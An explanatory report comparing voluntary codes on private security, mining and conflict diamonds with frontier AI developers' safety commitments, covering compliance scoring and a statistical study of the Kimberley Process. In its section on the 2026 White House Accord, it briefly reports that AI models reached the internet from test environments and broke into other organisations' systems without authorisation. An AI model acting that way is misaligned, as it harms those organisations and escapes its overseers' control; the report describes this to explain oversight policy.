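# What codes for private security, mining and diamonds teach about frontier AI safety commitments

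## The four codes and the abuses that led to them

A multi-stakeholder code is a voluntary set of rules that companies, governments and civil society groups agree on and oversee together, outside a treaty. Civil society here mostly means non-governmental organisations (NGOs), such as human rights campaigners. Members are usually divided into three "pillars", for government, industry and civil society, which govern the code together.

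Since 2000, four international schemes have tried to restrain violence around mines and oilfields, in the diamond trade and in the private security business. The Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights (2000) cover how oil, gas and mining companies guard their sites. The Kimberley Process (2003) certifies rough diamonds. The Montreux Document (2008) sets out states' obligations under international law when private military and security companies work in wars. The International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers (2010) addresses the companies themselves, and the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) has overseen it since 2013. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have been making voluntary safety promises since 2023. The older schemes are useful for judging those promises because they are roughly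 similar and have run long enough for outsiders to examine what members did.

The label fits the Voluntary Principles and ICoCA, which have all three pillars, better than it fits Kimberley or Montreux. Only governments are full participants in Kimberley, and Montreux is an understanding among states, with companies and NGOs as advisers.

### Why a code and not a treaty

A treaty places duties on states, which then have to enforce them at home. That works fairly well if a state controls its territory and the people it wants to regulate mostly stay there. Buzatu argues in *Towards an International Code of Conduct for Private Security Providers* that private security broke both assumptions. A company may have its office in one country, take a contract from the government of a second, and send guards to a third where the courts barely function.

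National laws that applied abroad did not fill the gap. In 1998, South Africa passed a law requiring people with ties to the country to get permission before providing military help abroad. Estimates of the number of people doing such work ranged from thousands to hundreds of thousands. Prosecutors won fewer than ten convictions, all through plea bargains that ended in fines, and the few defendants who went to trial were not convicted.

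Treaties did no better. Nigeria led a push for a UN convention against mercenaries in the late 1970s; states adopted it in 1989 and it came into force in 2001. The Stimson Center's *Private Actors, State Responsibility* (2024) counts 37 ratifications and finds little or no enforcement. In 2008 a UN working group released a draft convention on private military and security companies. Developing countries backed it, while the US and the UK, which had closer links to the industry, opposed it. Under that draft, only a state could have complained that another state was failing to regulate its companies, so a bereaved family would have needed a foreign government to take up its case. Buzatu helped run the talks that produced the International Code and so has a stake in that alternative, but the conviction and ratification figures are hard to dispute.

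Freeman, who led the oil and mining talks for the US State Department, recalls in *The Voluntary Principles at 20* that there was little chance the companies' home governments would impose binding rules.

Companies had their own reasons to negotiate. Apparent complicity in abuses had damaged the reputations of large American and British firms and exposed some of them to lawsuits in US courts, as Freeman told the US Senate in *Testimony of Bennett Freeman* (2008). A code also let each side interpret the text as it wished. According to *Moving Beyond Voluntarism*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, in the early days of the Voluntary Principles most companies stressed the word "voluntary" and most NGOs the word "principles". The few governments involved seemed to prefer the ambiguity because it spared them another duty. The vagueness probably made agreement easier, but it also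 left unclear what members could be held to.

### The Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights (2000)

Oil and mining companies often need armed protection, and the host country's police or soldiers frequently provide it. On 29 October 1990 a manager at Shell's Nigerian subsidiary wrote to the police commissioner of Rivers State to ask for "security protection" at Umuechem, in anticipation of an attack on the company's facilities. The manager preferred the paramilitary Mobile Police. Young people from the community then protested to demand electricity, water, roads and compensation for oil pollution. According to Human Rights Watch, the police killed about eighty unarmed demonstrators over two days and destroyed or badly damaged 495 houses.

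A BP director admitted to a House of Commons committee that Ocensa, the consortium that owned the pipeline from Colombia's oilfields, had supplied night-vision goggles to an army brigade. Amnesty International said the brigade had an atrocious human rights record, and BP sacked its security adviser for the region, as Process Engineering's *BP hit by human rights charges* reported.

The State Department and the British Foreign Office opened talks in February 2000 and released the Principles that December. Human Rights Watch's *Human Rights Principles Oil and Mining Companies Welcomed* (2000) lists BP, Shell, Chevron, Texaco, Enron, Rio Tinto and Freeport-McMoRan among the participating companies. Human Rights Watch itself also took part, as did Amnesty, two other human rights organisations and an international federation of energy and mining unions. Freeman describes a bargain in which the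 NGOs accepted the companies' need for protection and the companies accepted human rights safeguards on how they got it. The drafters finished in under a year, partly by releasing the Principles without an agreed governance or accountability framework.

The Principles are addressed to companies, and they are voluntary. The text that the Voluntary Principles Initiative, the membership body, maintains has three parts:

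- **Risk assessment.** Companies should study the potential for violence around a site, including the human rights records of the forces likely to guard it.
- **Public security.** Companies should press police and soldiers to keep people credibly implicated in abuses off company work, and to use force only when strictly necessary and in proportion to the threat. They should report credible allegations and follow the investigations.
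- **Private security.** Companies should hold hired guards to similar limits, where appropriate by writing them into contracts.

Nearly every clause uses the word "should". A mining company cannot give orders to a foreign army, so the clauses on public forces say it should use its influence. An outsider would struggle to establish whether a company had used enough.

### The Kimberley Process (2003)

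In the 1990s, rebel armies in Angola, Sierra Leone and the Democratic Republic of the Congo paid for their wars by selling diamonds from alluvial fields, where the stones lie a few inches or feet below the surface across wide stretches of land. *The Kimberley Process Certification Scheme for Rough Diamonds* (Smillie, 2005) estimates that towards the end of the decade these conflict diamonds made up as much as 15 per cent of the world's $10 billion annual output. The fighting killed hundreds of thousands of people, and its indirect effects killed many more.

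Two NGOs put pressure on the diamond industry, Global Witness with its work on Angola in 1998 and Partnership Africa Canada, Smillie's own organisation, with a report on Sierra Leone in 2000. The industry ignored them at first. But De Beers had until recently controlled more than 80 per cent of rough diamond production, and as much as 90 per cent of the world's rough stones passed through Antwerp. Both had a lot to lose if shoppers turned against a luxury whose price depended on sentiment. In May 2000 South Africa's minerals minister called governments, companies and NGOs to a meeting in Kimberley.

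An earlier certificate scheme had already failed by the time of the meeting. Since 1998 the Security Council had barred purchases of Angolan diamonds without a government certificate, but smugglers carried the stones to other countries and exported them from there. Certificates could work only if every country that mined, traded or polished diamonds used them. The United States, Russia and China were hostile at first, and persuading all the countries took about a dozen meetings. The negotiators agreed on the scheme at Interlaken, Switzerland, in November 2002, and it took effect in January 2003.

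Under the Kimberley Process, each participating government is expected to keep control of rough diamonds from the mine, or the point of import, to the point of export. Every export must travel in a tamper-proof package with a government certificate. Participants must turn away stones that arrive without a certificate, and must publish trade and production statistics so that others can compare one country's exports with another's imports.

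NGOs had wanted a compulsory agreement with independent monitoring. The text they got is not a treaty, and no government signed it. NGOs and the industry had taken part in the talks as equals, but they became observers in the scheme itself. The scheme is still more binding than its text suggests, because almost every serious participant had to pass new laws to carry it out. Those laws bind domestic diamond traders, and most of them punish violations with fines or prison and confiscation of the stones. Participants also refuse to trade rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme, which makes membership voluntary mainly in name.

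### The Montreux Document (2008)

The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq brought unprecedented numbers of private security personnel into conflict zones, along with complaints that they worked in a "legal vacuum". The Swiss government and the International Committee of the Red Cross began the Montreux process to show that no such vacuum existed, and first met in January 2006. The most notorious incident happened during the talks, in September 2007, when guards from the American company Blackwater killed 14 civilians and wounded 20 more in Nisour Square, Baghdad. It gave critics of the industry their strongest example. An American court at first dismissed the criminal case amid arguments over mishandled evidence, and nearly seven years passed before a jury convicted four of the guards.

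The discussions at Montreux were mainly among states, with industry, NGOs and academics contributing expertise. Seventeen states supported the document when it was adopted in September 2008, according to *The Montreux Document and the International Code of Conduct* (Van Amstel and Rodenhäuser, 2016).

The first part restates duties that states already have under international law. It sets them out separately for the state that hires the company, the state where the company operates, and the state where it is based. All three must, for example, do what is in their power to ensure respect for the law of armed conflict, and must deal with international crimes. The second part lists 73 good practices on matters such as licensing, contracts and monitoring. The document is not legally binding, although the law described in its first part is. A state joins by sending a letter to the Swiss foreign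 ministry, and by doing so publicly accepts the document's reading of its existing obligations.

Montreux has no certification and no complaints body. Participating states created a forum in 2014 to exchange experience, and it met every year until 2021, but the Stimson Center found no in-person meetings after that. Montreux has far less formal oversight than the other three schemes, so it is a useful comparison. If abuses fell as far under Montreux as under schemes with auditors and complaints committees, less of the decline could be attributed to the auditors and committees.

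### The International Code of Conduct (2010) and ICoCA (2013)

The Code arose from a gap in the Montreux Document. At the final meeting in September 2008, industry representatives welcomed the document but pointed out that it relied on states to put it into effect, and that their companies often worked where states were failing to do so. They asked Switzerland to help them develop regulation "with teeth" that would apply to the companies themselves.

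Industries rarely ask for this. According to Buzatu, security companies did because the public regarded them as violent and beyond the law, even though most worked without incident. They wanted one clear standard for good conduct and distance from mercenaries. The Swiss began work in January 2009. At a workshop that March, companies stressed that their personnel did not take direct part in hostilities and that much of their business lay outside wars. The drafters therefore based the Code mainly on human rights law, which also applies in peacetime, whereas the Montreux Document had relied on the law of armed conflict. Governments, human rights organisations, academics and the industry's clients joined in the drafting.

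Fifty-eight companies signed the Code in November 2010. It limits their use of force and detention and prohibits torture and human trafficking. It requires them to vet and train staff, manage weapons, run a grievance procedure, and refuse contracts that would conflict with it. The Code covers "complex environments", meaning places where the rule of law has broken down and the state has little capacity to respond, whether or not there is a war. A company that signs makes a public commitment, but its signature creates no treaty duty for any state.

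The drafters foresaw that a voluntary code might lack enforcement, so they included a promise to set up an independent oversight body within eighteen months, but this took almost three years. A temporary committee of companies, states and civil society groups agreed on the body's statutes in February 2013, and the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) opened in Geneva that September, with each of the three groups holding four of the twelve board seats. It is responsible for certifying companies' systems and policies, monitoring their conduct and handling complaints.

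### How to tell whether a code works

Evidence about these schemes comes from two kinds of measure that are easy to confuse. Process measures count what a member writes, reports or sets up, rather than what it does. Outcome measures track the harm the code is meant to reduce, such as battles or abuses.

Assessments of the Voluntary Principles use both process and outcome measures. The process measures come from the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Implementation Review (formerly Verification) Framework* (2026), under which a member gives fellow members a talk of 15 to 20 minutes on how its policies and procedures reflect the Principles, and two of them question it. Freeman uses an outcome measure, deaths at the hands of security forces, to argue that the Principles have saved lives. Looking back over a dozen years, Freeman names one fatal incident involving a member company, in which police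 killed three protesters at Cajamarca, Peru, in 2012. Freeman links almost all later fatal incidents to smaller companies outside the scheme, but admits that the evidence is circumstantial. Large companies may also differ from small ones in ways unrelated to membership.

The schemes have changed since their founding, and their present rules divide enforcement differently. Under the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Compliance Review Process* (2026), the Board considers allegations against a member, and the Plenary, the meeting of all members, votes on whether to end its membership. Since January 2026, company and NGO members have also had to offer their own complaints procedure. Kimberley uses peer review among governments. The World Diamond Council's *Deconstructing the Kimberley Process* lists this mechanism among the targets of a reform effort. At ICoCA, outside firms certify companies,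 and a committee with board members from all three pillars oversees complaints.

| Code | Who joins | Who checks | Who hears complaints | Who can expel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary Principles | Companies, governments, NGOs | Fellow members | Board; members' own procedures | Plenary, by vote |
| Kimberley Process | Governments | Governments, by peer review | No body for victims | Participating governments |
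| Montreux Document | States, international organisations | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| International Code of Conduct | Security companies, governments, NGOs | Outside certifiers; ICoCA | ICoCA complaints committee | ICoCA Board |

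## What AI developers have promised, and how far they have kept it

Frontier AI developers have made three rounds of joint promises to governments: at the White House in 2023, in Seoul in 2024, and at the White House again in September 2026. Many have also published their own safety frameworks, which set out how each company will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. None of the three rounds created anything like ICoCA, with its certifiers and complaints committee. To judge whether a company has kept its word, outsiders mostly have to rely on what it chooses to publish.

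### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies made the first set of promises in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed that September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple signed in July 2024. The three-page text contains eight commitments.

Two of the commitments concern the safety of products before release. The companies would carry out "red-teaming", in which staff and outsiders attack a model to find what harm it can do, and would share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. Two more concern security. The companies would guard their unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone who copies them can run the model, and would reward outsiders who report flaws. The last four, on public trust, cover marking AI-generated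 sound and images, reporting publicly on what models can and cannot do, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

The July text applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company well behind the leaders could have signed it and committed to very little. In September the White House changed the wording so that each company's promises covered any model stronger than its own current best. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation on the same subjects took effect. The commitments stayed in place after the Trump administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI.

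Much of the wording of the White House commitments is vague. Companies "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, advancing privacy and protecting children. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) ask what would count as enough protection for children, and whether it means stopping a model from producing abuse images or monitoring how young children use a chatbot. The Voluntary Principles' clauses on public forces raise much the same difficulty. The White House also set up no procedure for monitoring what the companies did next.

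### Seoul and the safety frameworks

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. Signatories from outside the United States included Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China.

The Seoul text is narrower than the 2023 one and easier to check. Each company agreed to decide at what point a severe risk from one of its models becomes intolerable, to explain how it would keep the risk below that point and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy the model at all. Each also agreed to publish a safety framework containing all this by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025, so outsiders knew what document to look for and when. But each company sets its own threshold, and one that sets it very high can comply in full without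 changing what it does.

A typical framework starts by naming a dangerous ability, such as giving a person with basic scientific training real help in making a biological weapon. The company tests new models for that ability. If a model has it, or comes close, the company is supposed to add stronger safeguards before going further. These might be tighter security around the weights or filters on what the model will answer.

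Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the Seoul summit. These three developers had therefore already published frameworks when they promised to do so.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball calls the agreement the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" but describes the same six companies and four-point plan.

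Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four steps that companies training and deploying frontier models should take:

1. Run internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. These should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and companies should ensure that models do not break into computer systems.
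2. Have an internal team check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they bring to light.
3. Have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work.
4. Have an independent committee of the board of directors receive reports from everyone involved in the first three steps and see that the company deals with what they find.

Recent testing incidents prompted the clause about breaking into systems. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed testing incidents of their own. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from earlier that month in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done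 enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow development. Midterm elections were five weeks away. Oil companies entered negotiations in 2000 under similar pressure.

Zuckerberg, one of the signatories, reportedly drafted the text. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation between him and House Speaker Mike Johnson. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that the two men sat next to each other at a state dinner for the Chinese president the week before the signing. Zuckerberg then talked to Huang and sent round a draft before the executives' lunch at the White House, and Huang gathered support among the guests. Politico confirmed the account with five people familiar with the meeting, two of whom said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text.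 Meta declined to comment to Politico. The process took about a week, compared with most of a year for the Voluntary Principles, which included NGOs in the talks.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Accord, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were at the lunch. Both companies had signed the earlier commitments in 2023 and in Seoul. Both have better records on the 2023 commitments than Nvidia, which signed the Accord, so a company's absence from the list is poor evidence that it is careless.

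The Accord creates no legal duties and sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies had to police themselves. The text leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) collected reactions from academics in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Shri Narayanan of the University of Southern California thought the Accord balanced regulation with room for innovation. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith, given the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

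Rugaber and colleagues also noticed that the companies were already taking some of the four steps in some form, or had previously promised to. This will make it harder to work out later what the Accord achieved. For example, a company might announce in December that it has a safety team when it already had one before the Accord.

The September text had no dates. The government set some deadlines after its AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, met the six companies on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The last commitment is weaker, since each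 company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by that date to review its compliance, in the White House wording published in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The dates are an improvement on 2023, when there were none. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan points out, and the list does not require a company to publish what its auditor finds. All five items are process measures, and a company could meet every deadline before anyone had examined a model.

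It is also unclear what the auditors are supposed to examine. In Mascellino's account of the September text, they assess whether the company's controls work. According to the White House's December statement, they "monitor model safety", which sounds like a larger job. A company could pass an audit that checks whether it ran its tests on schedule, yet fail one in which the auditor tests the models.

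### Scoring the 2023 commitments

The 2023 commitments are the only round old enough for a detailed study of conduct. Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen signatories. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, which made 480 judgements. A company earned a point if they found one of its own public documents showing that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. They did not count press reports, leaks or outside analysis, and they stopped collecting documents on 31 December 2024. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

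The four researchers gathered the main documents by hand, including blog posts, technical reports, product policies and safety frameworks. They then ran a script that asked the AI search service Perplexity about every pairing of company and indicator, and they read the pages it found. Two of them scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. All four discussed the rest until they settled on a score for each.

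Wang and colleagues call that agreement substantial, which is a little generous. About half of the scores awarded a point, so two people scoring at random would have agreed roughly half the time. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' ambiguous wording. If two people who had studied the text closely differed on a quarter of the items, a company and its critics could easily differ on more.

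The average score was 53% in the preprint. The abstract of the published conference paper by Wang and colleagues gives 54%, although its results section still gives 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). IBM was next with 53%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while every other company had signed at least fifteen months before.

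| Commitment | Indicators | What the scorers found |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every kind of risk named |
| Information sharing | 4 | All 16 belonged to a forum; only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements with the government to share non-public information |
| Model weight security | 3 | Average 17%; 11 companies scored zero |
| Reporting of flaws by outsiders | 2 | Average 34%; 8 companies scored zero |
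| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 4 | Average 92%; 14 companies scored full marks |
| Public reporting | 7 | All 16 reported what their models could do |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | No company showed support for helping citizens understand AI |

OpenAI, for example, earned 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3%. It got full marks on red-teaming, information sharing, outside reporting and marking AI content, 13 points in all. It got two of three points on model weights because it described a secure research environment and access controls but no programme for detecting insider threats. It got five of seven on public reporting, missing the points for reporting its models' limitations and suitable uses. It lost a point on research because the scorers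 found too little evidence that it had empowered its trust and safety team. It also missed the point for public understanding, which no company got.

The paper gives two figures for the low score on model weights, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results section. The company scores show that 17% is correct. Three indicators for sixteen companies make 48 possible points. Eleven companies got none, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft got two each. The remaining two scored above zero but below two, so they must have got one each. That makes eight points out of 48, or 17%.

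A high score can overstate what a company has done. Eight of the sixteen companies make no models that produce sound or images, so the scorers gave each of them all four points for marking such content. Those points added 13 percentage points to each company's score, as much as Apple's entire score. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84% for marking, which is still the best result for any commitment. Every company also got a point for joining a forum on information sharing, because all of them belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. It was unclear whether anyone shared information about risks there, so the scorers gave a separate point for doing so, and only seven companies got it.

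The scorers also gave a company credit for a good step even when something else it did worked against that step. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

### Why a zero may mean silence

A zero means the scorers found no adequate public evidence. The company may have broken its promise, or it may have kept it without publishing evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required the companies to publish anything. The scorers may also have missed a document, since companies take pages down or place them several layers deep in their websites.

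Silence is easier to excuse on model weight security than on the other promises, because a company that explained exactly how it watches for thieves among its own staff would help them avoid detection. So the eleven scores of zero do not show that those companies left their weights unguarded. But companies can evidently disclose something without giving much away. For each of the three indicators, at least one company met it, and Anthropic met one by stating that it has an insider risk programme. Some of the eleven also do little or no model development of their own, so the promise hardly applies to them.

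Silence about bounties for reporting flaws is harder to excuse. Bounties work only if outsiders know about them, so a company that offers them has every reason to advertise them. Half the companies scored zero, probably because they had no programme covering AI, or none that a researcher could easily use.

The seven indicators on public reporting differ from the others because the companies had promised to publish this information. If OpenAI did not publicly report its models' limitations, then by the scorers' standard it broke its promise. This commitment is therefore the best place to start when using the scores as evidence of broken promises. Every company reported what its models could do, which it would want to tell customers anyway, and the scorers suggest that market incentives explain this reporting.

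Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review had earlier avoided part of the problem by asking the companies directly. She wrote to the seven original signatories in 2024, a year after they had signed, and all but Inflection replied. Wang and colleagues report that she found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, and less on information sharing, outside reporting and public reporting. Their own results largely agree. The two methods have different weaknesses, because Heikkilä relied on what companies told her and Wang and colleagues on what companies published, but none of them could look inside a company.

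Wang and colleagues propose that signatories publish a report six months after signing that says what they have done about each commitment and what they changed because of the promise. The Accord sets no deadline for such a report.

### Forum members and early signatories

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Early signatories also scored higher, with the July 2023 group averaging 69% and the September group 45%.

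The scores cannot show whether joining an industry body makes companies keep their promises. The Forum may have had some effect, since it publishes technical reports meant partly to help members meet voluntary commitments.

The two patterns are almost the same, because the July group consists of the six Forum members plus Inflection. Inflection scored 37%, lower than the average for companies that signed in September. One company is weak evidence, but the only early signatory outside the Forum got no visible benefit from signing early.

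The six Forum members are also large or well-funded developers of frontier models. The commitments were written with such companies in mind, and they publish long technical documents about their models whether or not they have promised to. A business software company such as Salesforce has less to say about model weights. Even the September group had had more than fifteen months to produce documents, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group scored higher because its existing business practices fitted the commitments better.

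Companies could also earn points for things they had done before they promised to do them. The search script covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, half a year before anyone signed. Amazon and Meta had belonged to the Forum for only about seven months when the scoring stopped, and some of the work that earned their points may predate their membership.

The comparison is also slightly circular. Most of the companies that scored the point for a forum that shares information about risks did so by belonging to the Frontier Model Forum. This accounts for at most about 3 percentage points of the 34-point gap between its members and non-members, so it matters much less than the other problems.

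A researcher would need scores from before July 2023, or from similar companies that never signed, to find out whether the promises changed anything. Wang and colleagues have neither, and they acknowledge that public information can't settle whether the companies acted differently because of the commitments. Freeman's evidence for the Voluntary Principles has the same weakness.

### Who met the Seoul deadline

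The Seoul commitments are easier to score on one point, because a signatory that has not published a framework has not kept its promise. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tracks the frameworks. In March 2025, a few weeks after the Paris summit, it counted twelve companies that had published one: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. All twelve had signed in Seoul or joined afterwards, so 60% of the twenty signatories had published a framework, though xAI's was still marked as a draft.

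The eight signatories missing from METR's list were 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The Seoul text set no penalty, and a company that missed the date remained a signatory. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum had published by then, but three had done so before the Seoul promise or just as they made it, so their frameworks cannot be credited to it. The deadline probably had more influence on Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which all published theirs in the first half of February 2025, within days of the summit.

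## Whether the codes reduced the harm they were aimed at

Companies and governments choose whether to join a code, which makes it hard to tell what the code achieved. A mining company that already trains its guards well gives up little by joining, so members may have fewer shootings than other companies even if the code changes nothing. The opposite bias is also possible, because companies that work in the most violent places have the most to gain from a code's reputation. If they are the ones that join, members will look worse than outsiders.

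Three economists avoided this problem in studying the Kimberley Process. There is much less evidence on the other three schemes, and a good deal of it consists of counts of laws, policies and contracts rather than deaths.

### Comparing places instead of members

*Can International Initiatives Promote Peace?* (Binzel, Fehr and Link, 2024) studies whether the Kimberley Process reduced fighting in Africa. It compares places where people could probably dig diamonds from riverbeds with places where they probably could not, a difference that depends on geology. It does not compare member countries with non-members, because a country's conflicts may affect its decision to join. There were also few useful non-members, since fourteen African countries, including all the major diamond exporters, took part from the start.

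Their method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in the places a policy targeted and subtracts the change everywhere else over the same years. If battles became rarer across Africa for reasons unrelated to diamonds, the subtraction removes that part of the fall. The method assumes that both groups of places would have changed by the same amount without the policy. Nobody can check this directly, but it is more plausible if both followed similar trends before the policy.

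Binzel and colleagues divided Africa into half-degree squares, about 55 kilometres a side at the equator, and kept 10,128 of them. They identified 689 as likely to have river diamonds, using earlier work by the economist Anouk Rigterink, who located the old rock formations that can contain diamonds and followed rivers downstream from them for up to 600 kilometres. A map of actual diggings would have been less reliable, because fighting affects where people dig and records of small-scale digging are poor. Some of the 689 squares presumably have no diamonds worth digging, so the effect in real diamond areas may be larger than the estimate.

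*A Diamond Curse?* (Lujala, Gleditsch and Gilmore, 2005) found a strong association between diamonds and the outbreak of civil war, especially for river diamonds, which individuals can dig with simple tools. The results were more mixed once the analysis accounted for other known causes of war.

The outcome in the Kimberley study is whether a square had at least one battle in a given year from 1997 to 2013. A battle is a violent clash between two politically organised armed groups, and the records come from ACLED, a project that logs conflict events. These are the average yearly shares of squares with a battle:

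| Period | River-diamond squares | Other squares | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2000 | 8.6% | 3.6% | 5.0 |
| 2002–2005 | 3.8% | 3.1% | 0.7 |
| 2006–2009 | 2.9% | 3.3% | −0.4 |
| 2010–2013 | 4.1% | 5.1% | −1.0 |

The share fell by 4.8 points in diamond squares and by 0.5 points elsewhere between the first two periods. The 4.3-point difference is a rough estimate of the scheme's effect.

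Binzel and colleagues estimate the effect more carefully with a regression:

$$Y_{i,t} = \alpha + \sum_{k=1}^{4} \beta_k \,(\text{Diamond}_i \times \text{Period}_k) + \phi_t + \delta_i + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

- $Y_{i,t}$ is 1 if square $i$ had a battle in year $t$, and 0 if it did not.
- $\alpha$ is a constant.
- $\text{Diamond}_i$ is 1 for a river-diamond square and 0 for any other.
- $\text{Period}_k$ marks the four periods in the table. The year 2001 has no marker, so it is the base for all of them.
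- $\beta_k$ is the result of interest: how far the gap between diamond and other squares in period $k$ differs from the gap in 2001.
- $\phi_t$ absorbs anything that changed across the whole of Africa in year $t$.
- $\delta_i$ absorbs anything permanently different about square $i$, such as its terrain.
- $\varepsilon_{i,t}$ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

For 2002–2005, $\beta$ is −0.055, a fall of 5.5 percentage points from 2001. Dividing this by 8.6, the average for 1997–2000, gives a fall of 64%, but the two figures have different starting points. In the regression, the gap between diamond squares and the rest of Africa was 1.1 points smaller in 1997–2000 than in 2001, so the fall from the earlier period is 5.5 − 1.1 = 4.4 points, or 51% of 8.6. On this base, the researchers' claim that fighting more than halved only just holds. In an average year, about 59 of the 689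 diamond squares had a battle before the scheme, and about 26 did in 2002–2005. If those squares had followed the rest of Africa, the second number would have been about 56.

The estimate grows to 6.5 points in 2006–2009 and 7.2 in 2010–2013. The last increase occurred because battles increased less in diamond areas than elsewhere after 2010.

### Angola, Sierra Leone and the choice of base year

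The civil wars in Angola and Sierra Leone both ended in 2002. Binzel and colleagues also treat 2002 as the scheme's first year. The official start was January 2003, but governments had agreed in March 2002 to start issuing certificates immediately if they could. The timing makes it easy to credit the scheme with peace that came for other reasons. Angola's war ended suddenly when the rebel leader died. Guidolin and La Ferrara, in *Diamonds Are Forever, Wars Are Not*, found that shares in diamond companies with Angolan concessions lost about 4% relative to their normal returns after his death, so the news seems to have surprised investors.

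Leaving out both countries cuts the estimate for 2002–2005 from 5.5 points to 2.8. The smaller figure is borderline statistically significant, and it is not significant under one of the paper's alternative ways of calculating the margin of error. The yearly figures are somewhat more encouraging. Without the two countries, the fall is small in 2002 and 2003 and becomes statistically significant in 2004, roughly as one would expect of a scheme that took effect in January 2003.

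The choice of 2001 as the base year matters more here than in the main result because, outside Angola and Sierra Leone, 2001 was an unusually bad year for diamond areas compared with other places. The table below compares the published estimates for 2002–2005 with the same estimates measured from the 1997–2000 average, calculated by subtracting the paper's coefficient for 1997–2000.

| Version | Fall from 2001 (points) | Fall from 1997–2000 (points) |
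|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| Without Angola and Sierra Leone | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Without squares likely to have deep-mined diamonds | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| With country-by-year controls | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| With a different conflict database | 5.1 | 3.4 |

Without the two countries, the fall in the first four years could be as small as one point. It reaches 2.2 points in 2006–2009 and 2.7 in 2010–2013. The paper gives no margin of error for falls measured this way, so one point may be indistinguishable from zero. Part of the published 2.8-point fall may be a return to normal after a bad year. But the gap had been widening before 2001, so the scheme may also have reversed a worsening trend. Every estimate shows a fall, but its size is much less certain than the published figure implies.

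Country-by-year controls compare diamond squares only with other squares in the same country and year. With these controls, the fall is 4.5 points in 2002–2005, 3.7 in 2006–2009 and 2.9 in 2010–2013. The controls would remove the effect of a peace deal that calmed all of Sierra Leone equally, but not the effect of one that mainly calmed the diamond districts, where rebels had a special reason to fight. A stricter test would apply the controls and also leave out Angola and Sierra Leone, but the paper does not include one.

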